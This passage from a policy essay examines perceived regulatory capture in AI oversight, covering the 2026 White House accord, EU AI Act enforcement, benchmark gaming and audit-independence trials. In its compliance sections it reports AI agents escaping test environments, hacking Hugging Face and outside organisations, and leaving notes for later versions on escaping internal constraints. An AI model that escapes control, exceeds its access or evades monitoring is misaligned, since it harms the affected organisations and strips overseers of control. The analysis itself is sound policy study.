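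Many other polls measure attitudes to the technology rather than to its overseers. R Street cites a Pew poll in which 57% of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high and 25% rated its benefits as high. In a British survey cited by Birhane and colleagues, 72% of people said they would need stronger regulation to feel comfortable with AI. CSIS wrote in June 2026 that most Americans remained deeply sceptical of AI's benefits, which put them at odds with the administration's light approach. People who want more regulation do not necessarily trust the current regulator, and their demand may even be a sign that they don't.

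Even the questions about trust do not measure perceived capture. A person who doubts that the government will regulate AI effectively may think that officials are honest but slow, underpaid or poorly trained. Better training would help with poor skills, but it might not help if officials really were serving somebody else. To measure perceived capture, researchers would need to ask whose interests a specific body, such as CAISI or the European Commission, serves. They would also need to survey engineers and compliance staff inside the labs, because their cooperation matters most and a national sample includes hardly any of them.

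The three charges also make it hard to design a reform that would reassure everyone. R Street would like private bodies to do most of the overseeing. They would compete for business, and one that approved unsafe models would lose its credibility and then its customers. This would reassure someone who fears a politicised or captured regulator, because there would be no single body to capture. But Birhane and colleagues list calls for self-regulation among the narratives that justify capture, so a reader who shares their view would see the same reform as the industry escaping oversight.

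They do not object to private auditing itself, and they recommend independent audits as one countermeasure. The two camps disagree about who chooses the auditor and who can see the results. If a government agency assigned auditors to labs, that would relieve the worry that companies could buy a favorable verdict, but it would alarm anyone who thought the agency took orders from a political party. Letting labs choose their own auditors would relieve the second worry and raise the first. The United States adopted that arrangement in September 2026.

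### Auditors chosen by the companies they audit

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The accord is one page long, plus a page for signatures. It covers AI in general, and *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.

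The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", which Mascellino lists. First, a company should have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that prevent the models from breaking into other systems. Second, an internal team should check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems. Third, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" should assess the controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board should receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company acts on them. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and according to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

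Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, he justified leaving the work to the companies by saying that the models are very complex and hard for an outsider to get into. Such dependence on industry knowledge can make even an honest regulator look captured. Building up expertise in government would reduce that dependence.

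The participants disagreed about what they had signed. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei called the accord only "a start", and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said much the same. Among outside observers, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, called the accord in many ways a positive step that left other questions about frontier AI unanswered. This split is roughly what we would expect if people judge an arrangement by the kind of capture they fear most.

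The accord set no deadlines, but in early December the companies agreed on some with Clayton's task force. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The list names SpaceX, which now owns xAI. It sets no deadline for any auditor to finish.

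Under these deadlines, each company has to hire its auditor at least a month before the standards that the auditor will check are due. An accountant auditing a company's books can compare them with accounting rules that somebody else wrote, but these auditors may start work with no agreed standard and then have to check the company against one it wrote for itself. A company could therefore pass an honest audit because it had set itself easy standards.

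Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, identifies a more basic gap in the accord, which asks for independent assessments without saying who is qualified to carry them out, what independence requires, or what should happen when an auditor has a conflict of interest. A lab could keep its promise by hiring a firm that had helped to design the controls under review, limiting the work to a few risks and publishing a favourable result. It could also keep its promise by hiring specialists with no other ties to it, giving them plenty of evidence and letting them report whatever they found. Desai adds that the difference would become clear only when an auditor made an unwelcome finding and the developer disputed it or tried to narrow the scope.

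Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of their commercial relationships, published methods and outside review of their work, with accreditation "where appropriate". Desai also runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI audits, as the article discloses. Stricter requirements would bring such firms more business and could exclude unaccredited competitors, which might include a small non-profit with better technical knowledge. In R Street's terms, Desai could be both a Baptist and a bootlegger. But readers can check the criticism without trusting Desai, because the companies' promise is short and does not define "independent".

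Audits can still be honest without these definitions, and some companies may well choose demanding auditors. But outsiders will not be able to tell which companies did, because under the four layers the auditor reports to the company's own board and nobody is required to publish the reports. As in the game models of regulators with reputations, an honest overseer gains nothing from its honesty if people cannot distinguish it from a lenient one. A lab that paid for a demanding audit could therefore end up with the same reputation as one that paid for an easy audit, and would have less reason to pay for a demanding one again.

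### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators need information from inside a company, and much of it comes from individual employees. On 9 October 2026, ten days after the signing, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press described the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

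OpenAI said there had been a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found that the three researchers had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

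The two accounts partly overlap. Someone whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still pass on information the company had not cleared for release. A company has legitimate reasons to control such information, because details of an unreleased model could help competitors or attackers, and an evaluator working under an agreement with the company has usually accepted some limits on what it receives. But a company can also enforce a genuine rule for a bad reason. If OpenAI had tolerated the same informal sharing when the news was good, the rule would look like a pretext.

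To decide between the accounts, an outsider would need to know what the researchers sent, what the policy and the agreement with METR allowed, and how OpenAI had treated other employees who did similar things. The published statements include none of this. Each side also has an interest in its own version, since OpenAI must defend the dismissals and the researchers their reputations.

The timing of the dismissals made an innocent explanation harder to believe. On the day of the accord, the New York Times had reported that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Nothing in the public record connects that report to the dismissals, but many people will have read about both within two weeks.

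The spiral hypothesis may depend more on which account OpenAI's remaining staff believe than on which is correct. An engineer who believes the company's version would conclude that they should check the disclosure policy before writing to an evaluator, while one who believes the researchers' version would conclude that METR hears only what OpenAI wants it to hear and that helping it further is dangerous. Both may send METR less, but only the second sees the evaluator as captured, so fewer messages would not by themselves show that perceived capture was the cause.

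The letter is evidence that three people who were well placed to judge the mood among their colleagues feared such an effect, but not that the effect occurred. METR could look for one by comparing how often OpenAI's staff raised concerns unprompted before and after 9 October, and checking whether the rate changed similarly at other labs over the same months. It could then use an anonymous survey to ask those who had gone quiet whether they feared for their jobs, wanted to respect a confidentiality rule or no longer thought that the evaluator could act on what they told it.

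## How AI companies, developers and users have complied so far

AI companies have made formal safety promises to governments since 2023, and some of their duties have been law since 2025. The record of what they did is short and consists mostly of the companies' own publications and accusations by others. It rarely includes what anyone inside a company thought of the overseer. Each lapse also has simpler possible explanations than perceived capture: the rule was expensive to follow, rivals were not following it, its wording was unclear, or the penalty for breaking it was small.

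### Promises to the White House

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to attack their own models in search of weaknesses, share information about dangers and publish what their models could and could not do. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

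*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The team searched each company's own publications, up to the end of 2024, for evidence that it had met each indicator. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

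The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%.

| What the company's publications had to show | Companies that showed it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| It reports what its model can do | 16 |
| It belongs to a forum for sharing safety information | 16 |
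| It names uses for which its model is unsuitable | 15 |
| It shares information with other companies | 9 |
| It tests for every kind of risk the commitments list | 2 |
| It shares non-public information with the government | 2 |
| It gives its trust and safety team real resources or authority | 2 |
| It helps citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Companies did best on commitments that required little of them. They would describe what their models can do anyway to attract customers, and all 16 met the forum indicator by joining the same government consortium. The commitment to mark AI-generated sound and images had the highest average, 92%, but half of the companies made no models that generate either and mostly passed by default. The eight that did make them averaged 84%.

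Companies scored lowest on average for protecting model weights, and 11 showed no evidence of doing so. This average is 17% in the paper's abstract but 22.9% in its results. The individual scores fit the lower figure, since three companies met two of the three indicators and two others can have met only one each, for a total of eight out of a possible 48.

A score of zero means that a company published nothing, though it may still have acted. The companies had promised to protect their weights but not to describe how, and a detailed description could help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that public information doesn't show whether the companies changed their behaviour because of the promise or would have done the same without it.

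One pattern in the scores could be a sign of perceived capture. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that leading developers founded in July 2023, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged about 40%. The seven companies that signed the commitments in the first round also scored much higher than the eight that signed two months later. A company in the second group might have felt little obligation to honour the commitments because it thought the leading labs had arranged them with the White House to suit themselves.

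But the commitments also suited the leading labs better. Several later signatories mainly sold chips or business software, so promises about the most powerful models had less to do with their work. They may also have had fewer people to write safety reports. No signatory faced a penalty or even had its progress checked, which Wang and colleagues consider the main flaw in the design. The White House accord of September 2026 has no compliance record yet. Researchers could score its six signatories in the same way, but this time first ask the companies' staff whose interests they think the accord serves.

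### Who signed the European code

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed its whole code of practice for general-purpose AI, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and called the copyright rules an overreach. Meta refused to sign, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek is not on the list.

Meta gave its reasons in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", that the code created legal uncertainty, and that it went far beyond the AI Act (Euronews, 2025). The last point is a complaint about legitimacy, because it denies that the Commission had the authority to ask for so much. Kaplan did not allege capture, since he did not suggest that the code served a competitor. Cost would explain Meta's objections equally well, because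 a company that simply wanted fewer duties would probably have used the same argument.

Meta refused to sign the EU AI Act code of practice, though it could have accepted part of it, as xAI did. MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) notes that the Commission had already told companies they could opt out of individual chapters, so Meta seems to have objected to more than one chapter. Meta refused openly, as did the programmers who protested encryption controls in the 1990s by defying them, but it broke no law and took a much smaller risk.

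Signing the EU code of practice is also poor evidence that a company trusts the Commission. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that companies that signed could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. Working out another way costs money. Google signed while warning that the Act and the code could slow the development of AI in Europe. Signing may have been the cheapest option even for a company with a low opinion of the Commission.

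### After the Commission gained its powers

Conduct since 2 August 2026 is more informative, because the Commission can now enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

Before that date, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, relied mainly on persuasion. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler calls its approach in those months "very cooperative". Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, so this view comes from the side being supervised.

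Friendly supervision did not get all developers to publish the summary of their training data that the Act requires. Many had provided only sketchy information or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In late August the Commission formally asked more than 30 companies how they were complying with European copyright rules. These companies had not published the summary or had not answered its informal questions. A company that ignores a formal request will receive another, and can then be fined for not answering.

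Self-interest is enough to explain the missing summaries. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) explains that these disclosure rules are meant to let copyright holders and others check whether a company respected their interests. A detailed summary might therefore help someone sue the company, or show competitors where to find good data. A lab would have both worries even if it fully trusted the AI Office. Orr argues that even a complete summary leaves out the practices, standards and reasoning behind the data, so a lab could obey the rule without revealing much that matters.

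Comparing companies' responses before and after August, when the office gained the power to fine them, could show how much of their earlier silence was due to weak penalties. The companies and the office were the same, and nothing obvious happened that month to make the office look more or less captured. If companies that had ignored informal questions promptly gave full answers to the formal ones, the most likely reason would be fear of a fine. Outsiders cannot make this comparison yet because they have not seen the answers.

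The Commission is also asking about two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. The Office then sent them formal requests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November it was still asking for more information, including how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their safety practices since.

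Both companies had signed the code, so signing did not guarantee answers that satisfied the regulator. But the companies may have provided insufficient documents without meaning to be evasive. A company still investigating an incident may not know the answers, and one that has to guess what a regulator wants may guess wrong.

The law is also unclear. Lawyers told Euronews that the Act exempts research, which could put a model's behaviour during testing outside its scope. A lab that withheld details of a test for that reason would be acting on its reading of the law, and might do the same even if it admired the regulator.

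Enforcement may also be weaker than the size of the fines suggests. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three campaign groups and several researchers and politicians complain that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, such as figures on computing power and test results.

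### When companies write their own rules

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating California's SB 53 by not following its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the framework required safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place.

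According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for a long time. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the meaning in the safety report it released with the model.

Both readings may be honest, but OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and benefited from the interpretation. When a contract is ambiguous, courts often rule against the side that drafted it. A California court may not treat a safety framework the same way. If it doesn't, a company is legally better off writing a vague framework, whatever it thinks of the state that enforces the law.

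SB 53 is more precise about critical safety incidents. According to the National Law Review, developers must report them within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law's small fines may also have mattered. OpenAI did not question California's motives in its reported answer. The dispute looks much more like the result of an unclear rule, and perhaps of commercial pressure to release the model, than of perceived capture.

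The hacking of Hugging Face led to a more serious accusation in August 2026, when a group of state attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have broken state and federal law, including consumer protection law. Their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) quotes reports that an AI agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints. It also quotes reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests, and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with data from several evaluations running at once.

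The letter's allegations are based on press reports, some from anonymous sources, and no court has tested them. If they are accurate, the last one suggests an explanation unrelated to attitudes to regulators. Employees who cannot read their test results in time will miss warnings even if they respect the rules and want to follow them.

### Compliance on paper

A company can also meet every formal requirement without becoming safer, which the literature calls symbolic compliance. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* defines it as adopting structures, documents or reviews that satisfy a regulator's expectations without materially changing what the company does or the risks it creates. Unlike gaming, it doesn't have to be intentional. A lab might set up a safety committee in good faith and then schedule it to meet after the release date can no longer be moved.

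The idea of symbolic compliance comes from older research on employment law. American anti-discrimination law was vague about what employers had to do, so companies created personnel offices, policies and complaint procedures. The sociologist Lauren Edelman showed that courts came to accept these as evidence that a company was obeying the law, even where its treatment of workers had not changed. The legal scholar Ari Waldman later found a similar pattern in privacy law. If Edelman is right, symbolic compliance spreads because companies copy the structures that protect their competitors in court.

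The review covers 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry and suggests that something similar is happening there. Companies have created specialist jobs, checklists and review boards, and many now routinely test for fairness. Yet in more than 120 of the studies, responsible AI work had a lower priority than building products. Practitioners often had too few colleagues and too little time, and some said they feared their work was becoming a box-ticking exercise.

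Most of these people wanted to do the work well, but they produced superficial assessments because deadline pressure from their own managers left no time for better ones. This counts against perceived capture as the main cause of empty paperwork, at least among specialists. Perceived capture may still influence their managers, since an executive who believes that a regulator serves a rival has one more reason to give the compliance team a small budget. But an executive who only wants to launch sooner would do the same.

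The studies can't separate these motives. Researchers used interviews in 106 of them, usually with a few dozen people, and ran controlled experiments in only two. The review's search ended in August 2025, before most of the events described above, and most of the studies concerned older kinds of AI. The review calls for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where the pressures may be different.

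It also reports that companies often expand their safety staff in anticipation of a law. This looks like compliance driven by the prospect of enforcement, so it should weaken if companies come to think the law will never arrive or that somebody will arrange an exemption for them.

### Publishing the best of ten scores

The clearest example of gaming in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by popularity. Visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model then turns the votes into a rating for each model. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

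*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the Arena let a small group of preferred companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also entered several versions of their own on the real site and found that this could bring an advantage even when the versions were identical.

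Publishing only the best score from several identical copies of a model can raise its rating, because each score includes some luck. Suppose ten copies are equally good, and chance shifts each score with a standard deviation of 10 points. The luckiest copy will score about 15 points too high on average. A company that publishes only that score reports the test truthfully but hides the nine results that would have let readers discount it. When the versions differ in quality, some of the gain is real, because the company has found the version that people prefer.

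Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the favoured companies and so had an interest in exposing the practice. The Arena's operators disputed much of the analysis and continued to allow private tests before release. Earlier that month, they had tightened their rules after Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 model that differed from the one it released publicly, saying that Meta had not interpreted their policy as they expected.

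Competition explains this behaviour well. A high ranking attracts customers and investors, and the rules permitted private testing without penalty. The companies that gained most had little reason to resent the Arena, which was treating them generously. Perceived capture could affect behaviour only later, among the companies left out. Once they learned that the ranking favoured larger rivals, they might demand the same privilege, withdraw, or tune their models more aggressively to the votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* does not measure what those companies believed or whether they changed their conduct afterwards.

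The Arena measures what people like, so a misleading rank there does not hide a dangerous model. But a lab could use the same method on a safety test. It could test ten versions of a model and report only the one that refused harmful requests most often, unless the evaluator counted every attempt.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

People doubted the independence of Epoch AI, the research group that created the FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch AI developed this set of very hard mathematics problems with the help of more than 60 mathematicians. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25.2% of them, when the previous best was 2%. It became widely known only afterwards that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see many of the problems.

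Epoch AI had acknowledged OpenAI's support in a footnote to a late revision of its paper, The Decoder reported. A post on the online forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, said the mathematicians had not known about the funding. Epoch AI replied there that its contract had limited what it could disclose, but that it should have insisted on being open with contributors. It confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions. It said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on them, and that a separate set of problems remained hidden from the company so that Epoch AI could check the results.

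OpenAI denied using the problems to develop o3, and the dispute produced no proof that it had. But outsiders had to rely on a spoken promise between the company and the evaluator it was paying. This is a small, well-documented case of perceived capture. The evaluator may have been entirely honest, but it had concealed the fact people would have wanted to know when judging its honesty.

The effect on cooperation is harder to establish. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, reported that six contributors had not known about OpenAI's exclusive access, and that most of them were not sure they would have taken part if they had. Her report directly links belief in an evaluator's independence to willingness to help it. But the evidence comes from a handful of people answering a hypothetical question during a public dispute, and it covers volunteers who write the tests, not the labs whose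 models are tested.

The dispute changed how Epoch AI reports its interests. Epoch AI promised in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to publish such agreements. Its benchmark page now states that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. In June 2026, Epoch AI also disclosed that it had corrected errors in 42% of the problems.

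Disclosure lets readers allow for the conflict of interest but does not remove it, because OpenAI still has access that its competitors lack. To test fairly whether disclosure restored confidence, researchers could ask mathematicians who know about the funding whether they would contribute now, then actually invite them and count how many accept.

### Users, employees and students

Ordinary users can avoid rules much more easily than large companies. On 25 July 2025 the United Kingdom began requiring pornography sites, and other services that carry material harmful to children, to check visitors' ages. Many people responded by installing a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a visitor appear to be in another country. Proton, which sells VPNs, reported that hourly British sign-ups rose by more than 1,400% almost immediately. Ofcom, the regulator, later reported that the number of daily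 VPN users had roughly doubled, then fallen part of the way back.

The timing makes it very likely that the age checks caused the jump in VPN use. Sign-ups at one company exaggerate the jump, because a large percentage rise can start from a small number. Ofcom's figure for daily use is a better guide. Neither figure shows why people used VPNs. Some disliked having to show identity documents to a pornography site, some feared a data leak and some were under 18. Using a VPN was legal, so people had no reason to avoid it for fear of punishment.

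This behaviour shows how fast people leave a regulated service when the alternative costs a few pounds a month. AI users could react similarly to an unpopular rule, by switching to a foreign chatbot or to a model they run on their own computer. The behaviour does not show whether users thought the regulator was captured, because they may have distrusted the website collecting their documents rather than Ofcom.

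Employees often use AI in ways that break their employer's rules. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for a report published in 2025. Almost half of the employees who used AI admitted using it in ways that broke company policy, and 57% said they had hidden their use. Only about 40% said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI.

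Few workplaces have an AI policy, which suggests that the rules are unclear, and the time AI saves is an obvious motive for breaking them. A worker might also think that a ban protects the company's lawyers at the staff's expense. That would resemble perceived capture, but an employer openly serves its own interests, so workers do not expect the neutrality they might expect from a regulator. People reported their own breaches, so the true figures could be higher.

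Research on students comes closer to measuring belief and behaviour together, although the best-known work long predates chatbots. For *Academic Dishonesty* (1993), Donald McCabe and Linda Treviño surveyed more than 6,000 students at 31 American colleges. Students said they cheated less if they understood and accepted their college's rules, or if they expected classmates to report them. Beliefs about peers mattered most, and students who thought others cheated were the most likely to cheat themselves.

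This fits the tax models, in which people comply partly because others do. But as in other surveys of rule-breaking, people who have cheated have a reason to call the rules unfair. A university could avoid this problem by asking students in the first week whether they think its AI policy is fair and whom it protects. It could then randomly choose which classes help write their own policy, and compare the essay drafts students save as they work with what they later declare about using AI.

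### Measuring belief and behaviour together

None of the company records above covers both what people believed about an overseer and what they then did. Wang and colleagues scored conduct but not belief, and the interviews on responsible AI recorded opinions without comparing them with what the company later filed. The Commission's requests are producing a much better record of conduct, but an experiment on only about 30 companies would be too small. With 15 companies in each group, it could reliably detect only effects of about one standard deviation or larger, and most effects in the trials on police or taxpayers were far smaller.

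From 2 December 2027, the AI Act will require some organisations that use high-risk AI, such as public bodies, to assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights and send the results to a national authority. Uuk reports that the Commission is consulting on a standard template for these assessments until 15 January 2027. Researchers could recruit 800 of these organisations and ask the staff responsible for the assessments whose interests they think the template serves. They could then randomly choose half of the organisations to receive an accurate account of who had lobbied over the draft and what changed as a result, and send the other half a neutral note of the same length.

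Afterwards, raters who did not know which note an organisation had received would score how specific and candid its assessment was. Auditors would check a random sample of assessments against the systems they describe, because a long assessment can still be false. The staff would also estimate how many hours the work took, how clear the template was, how likely a fine was, and whether similar organisations would take the duty seriously. Their answers would help to separate the effect of legitimacy from the effects of workload, unclear wording, weak penalties and the behaviour of others.

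With 400 organisations in each group, the study could detect a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations, but it might miss a smaller real effect. If the account of lobbying shifted belief by 0.3 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of belief changed candour by 0.2 standard deviations, the groups would differ by only 0.06 standard deviations. Detecting that would take more than 4,000 organisations in each group. The study would therefore need information that changes beliefs substantially, and a pilot could test whether the lobbying record does.

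Researchers could compare the reports that a leading lab sends to different overseers about the same incident, which might have to be reported to both California and the European Commission. If the lab's staff trusted one overseer more and regularly told it more than the law required, neither the incident nor the lab's general attitude to regulation could explain the difference. The larger European fines still could, so the most revealing details would be those that neither overseer could have discovered or punished the lab for leaving out.

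## Trials and reforms that made oversight more independent

The White House accord lets each AI company hire its own auditor, as companies in most industries do. Polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat did the same until four economists persuaded the state's regulator to test an alternative. Their trial provides unusually direct evidence of what happens when someone other than the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. The United States also reformed oversight after the Enron scandal, as did Japan after the Fukushima accident. Those reforms lasted much longer than the trial, but their effects are harder to isolate.

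### Auditors that factories could not choose

Since 1996 a court order has required Gujarat's more polluting plants to send the regulator a yearly audit by an outside firm. Auditors had to visit three times a year and renew their certification every two years. They could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and they could lose their certification over a false report. But the plants chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements.

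The trial ran in 2009 and 2010 and covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. For about half of them, the researchers chose an auditor at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges remeasured 20% of these auditors' readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days later. In the second year, the researchers paid the more accurate half of these auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors.

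Near the end of the trial, the colleges also remeasured pollution at plants that had chosen their own auditors. In the table, "just under" means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| Share of readings | Plants that chose their auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Airborne particles just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particles just under the limit, according to rechecks | 19% | 14% |
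| All pollutants, falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| All pollutants, reported as within the limit over both years | 83% | 68% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some firms audited plants in both groups and reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest auditors.

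About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors than at the comparison plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty comparison plants account for part of the difference, and limiting the influence of the top 1% of readings reduces the difference to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings were genuine, since those plants had a record of violations.

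The researchers introduced the changes together, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay alone would have done much, because auditors could have kept the extra money and still skipped the measurements.

The trial also did not measure what plant managers thought of the regulator, but their behaviour suggests that they feared detection more than they trusted the new system. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. If managers had come to accept the rules, some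 plants slightly over the limit should have cut their pollution too. Plants with assigned auditors were also no more likely than the others to submit an audit.

More frequent inspections had a less certain effect. In a parallel trial, retired officials increased inspections at randomly chosen plants from about two a year to four. According to preliminary results in a companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), the regulator cited these plants for more violations, but their pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that an inspection was still several steps away from a penalty. The estimated effects of better audits and extra inspections are too close to show that better audits work better, but they suggest that inspections achieve little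 unless punishment is likely to follow.

A government could copy the Gujarat system for AI by charging labs a levy, assigning evaluators from a public list and paying a second team to repeat a fifth of the tests. Repeating a test would be harder than taking another water sample, because a model's measured abilities depend on how skilfully the testers prompt it, and the lab would have to preserve the exact version tested. Gujarat also had about 40 audit firms to choose from. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need a long time to learn a client's systems.

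### The audit regulator created after Enron

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts from investors. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million in 2000 for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work. At the time, accountants largely regulated themselves, with firms reviewing one another's work. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to register, inspect and discipline the auditors of listed companies.

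Fees on listed companies provide most of the board's funding, so it doesn't depend on donations from audit firms or a yearly grant from Congress. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, appoints the board's five members, only two of whom may be accountants. An audit firm generally cannot audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on the company's audit for that firm within the previous year. The law also stopped auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and made independent directors, instead of managers, responsible for hiring the auditor.

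But the audited company still pays the auditor. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen told Congress that companies should have to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not require it. The researchers knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

Inspection seems to have improved audits. The accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) studied foreign companies listed in the United States. Some of their governments let the board's inspectors in, while others kept them out. Auditors open to inspection reported more weaknesses in their clients' financial controls and more often warned that a client might fail. But the countries also differed in other ways, and their auditors may have too.

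Investors also seem to have gained confidence in company accounts. In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) compared companies that came under the new system at different times. They found that investors reacted more strongly to a company's earnings news once public oversight of its auditor began, which suggests that they found the figures more believable. This is good evidence that investors, who benefit from oversight, regained trust, but it does not show that auditors accepted the board's authority.

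Some clearly did not. A small Nevada audit firm that the board had criticised joined a lawsuit to have the board declared unconstitutional. In 2010 the Supreme Court made the board's members easier to remove but let the board continue. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, hired former board employees and obtained confidential lists of the audits inspectors planned to examine. Its staff then reworked the paperwork for some of those audits. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating on internal training exams. An AI lab could similarly hire a government tester who knew which questions the next evaluation would contain.

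Many audits remain poor. The board's inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinions in 46% of the audits reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so these rates overstate how common the problem is.

The board's funding has also been easier to keep independent than its leadership. The presidency changed hands in 2017, 2021 and 2025, and each time new leaders at the SEC replaced the board's chair. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the plan.

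### The nuclear regulator created after Fukushima

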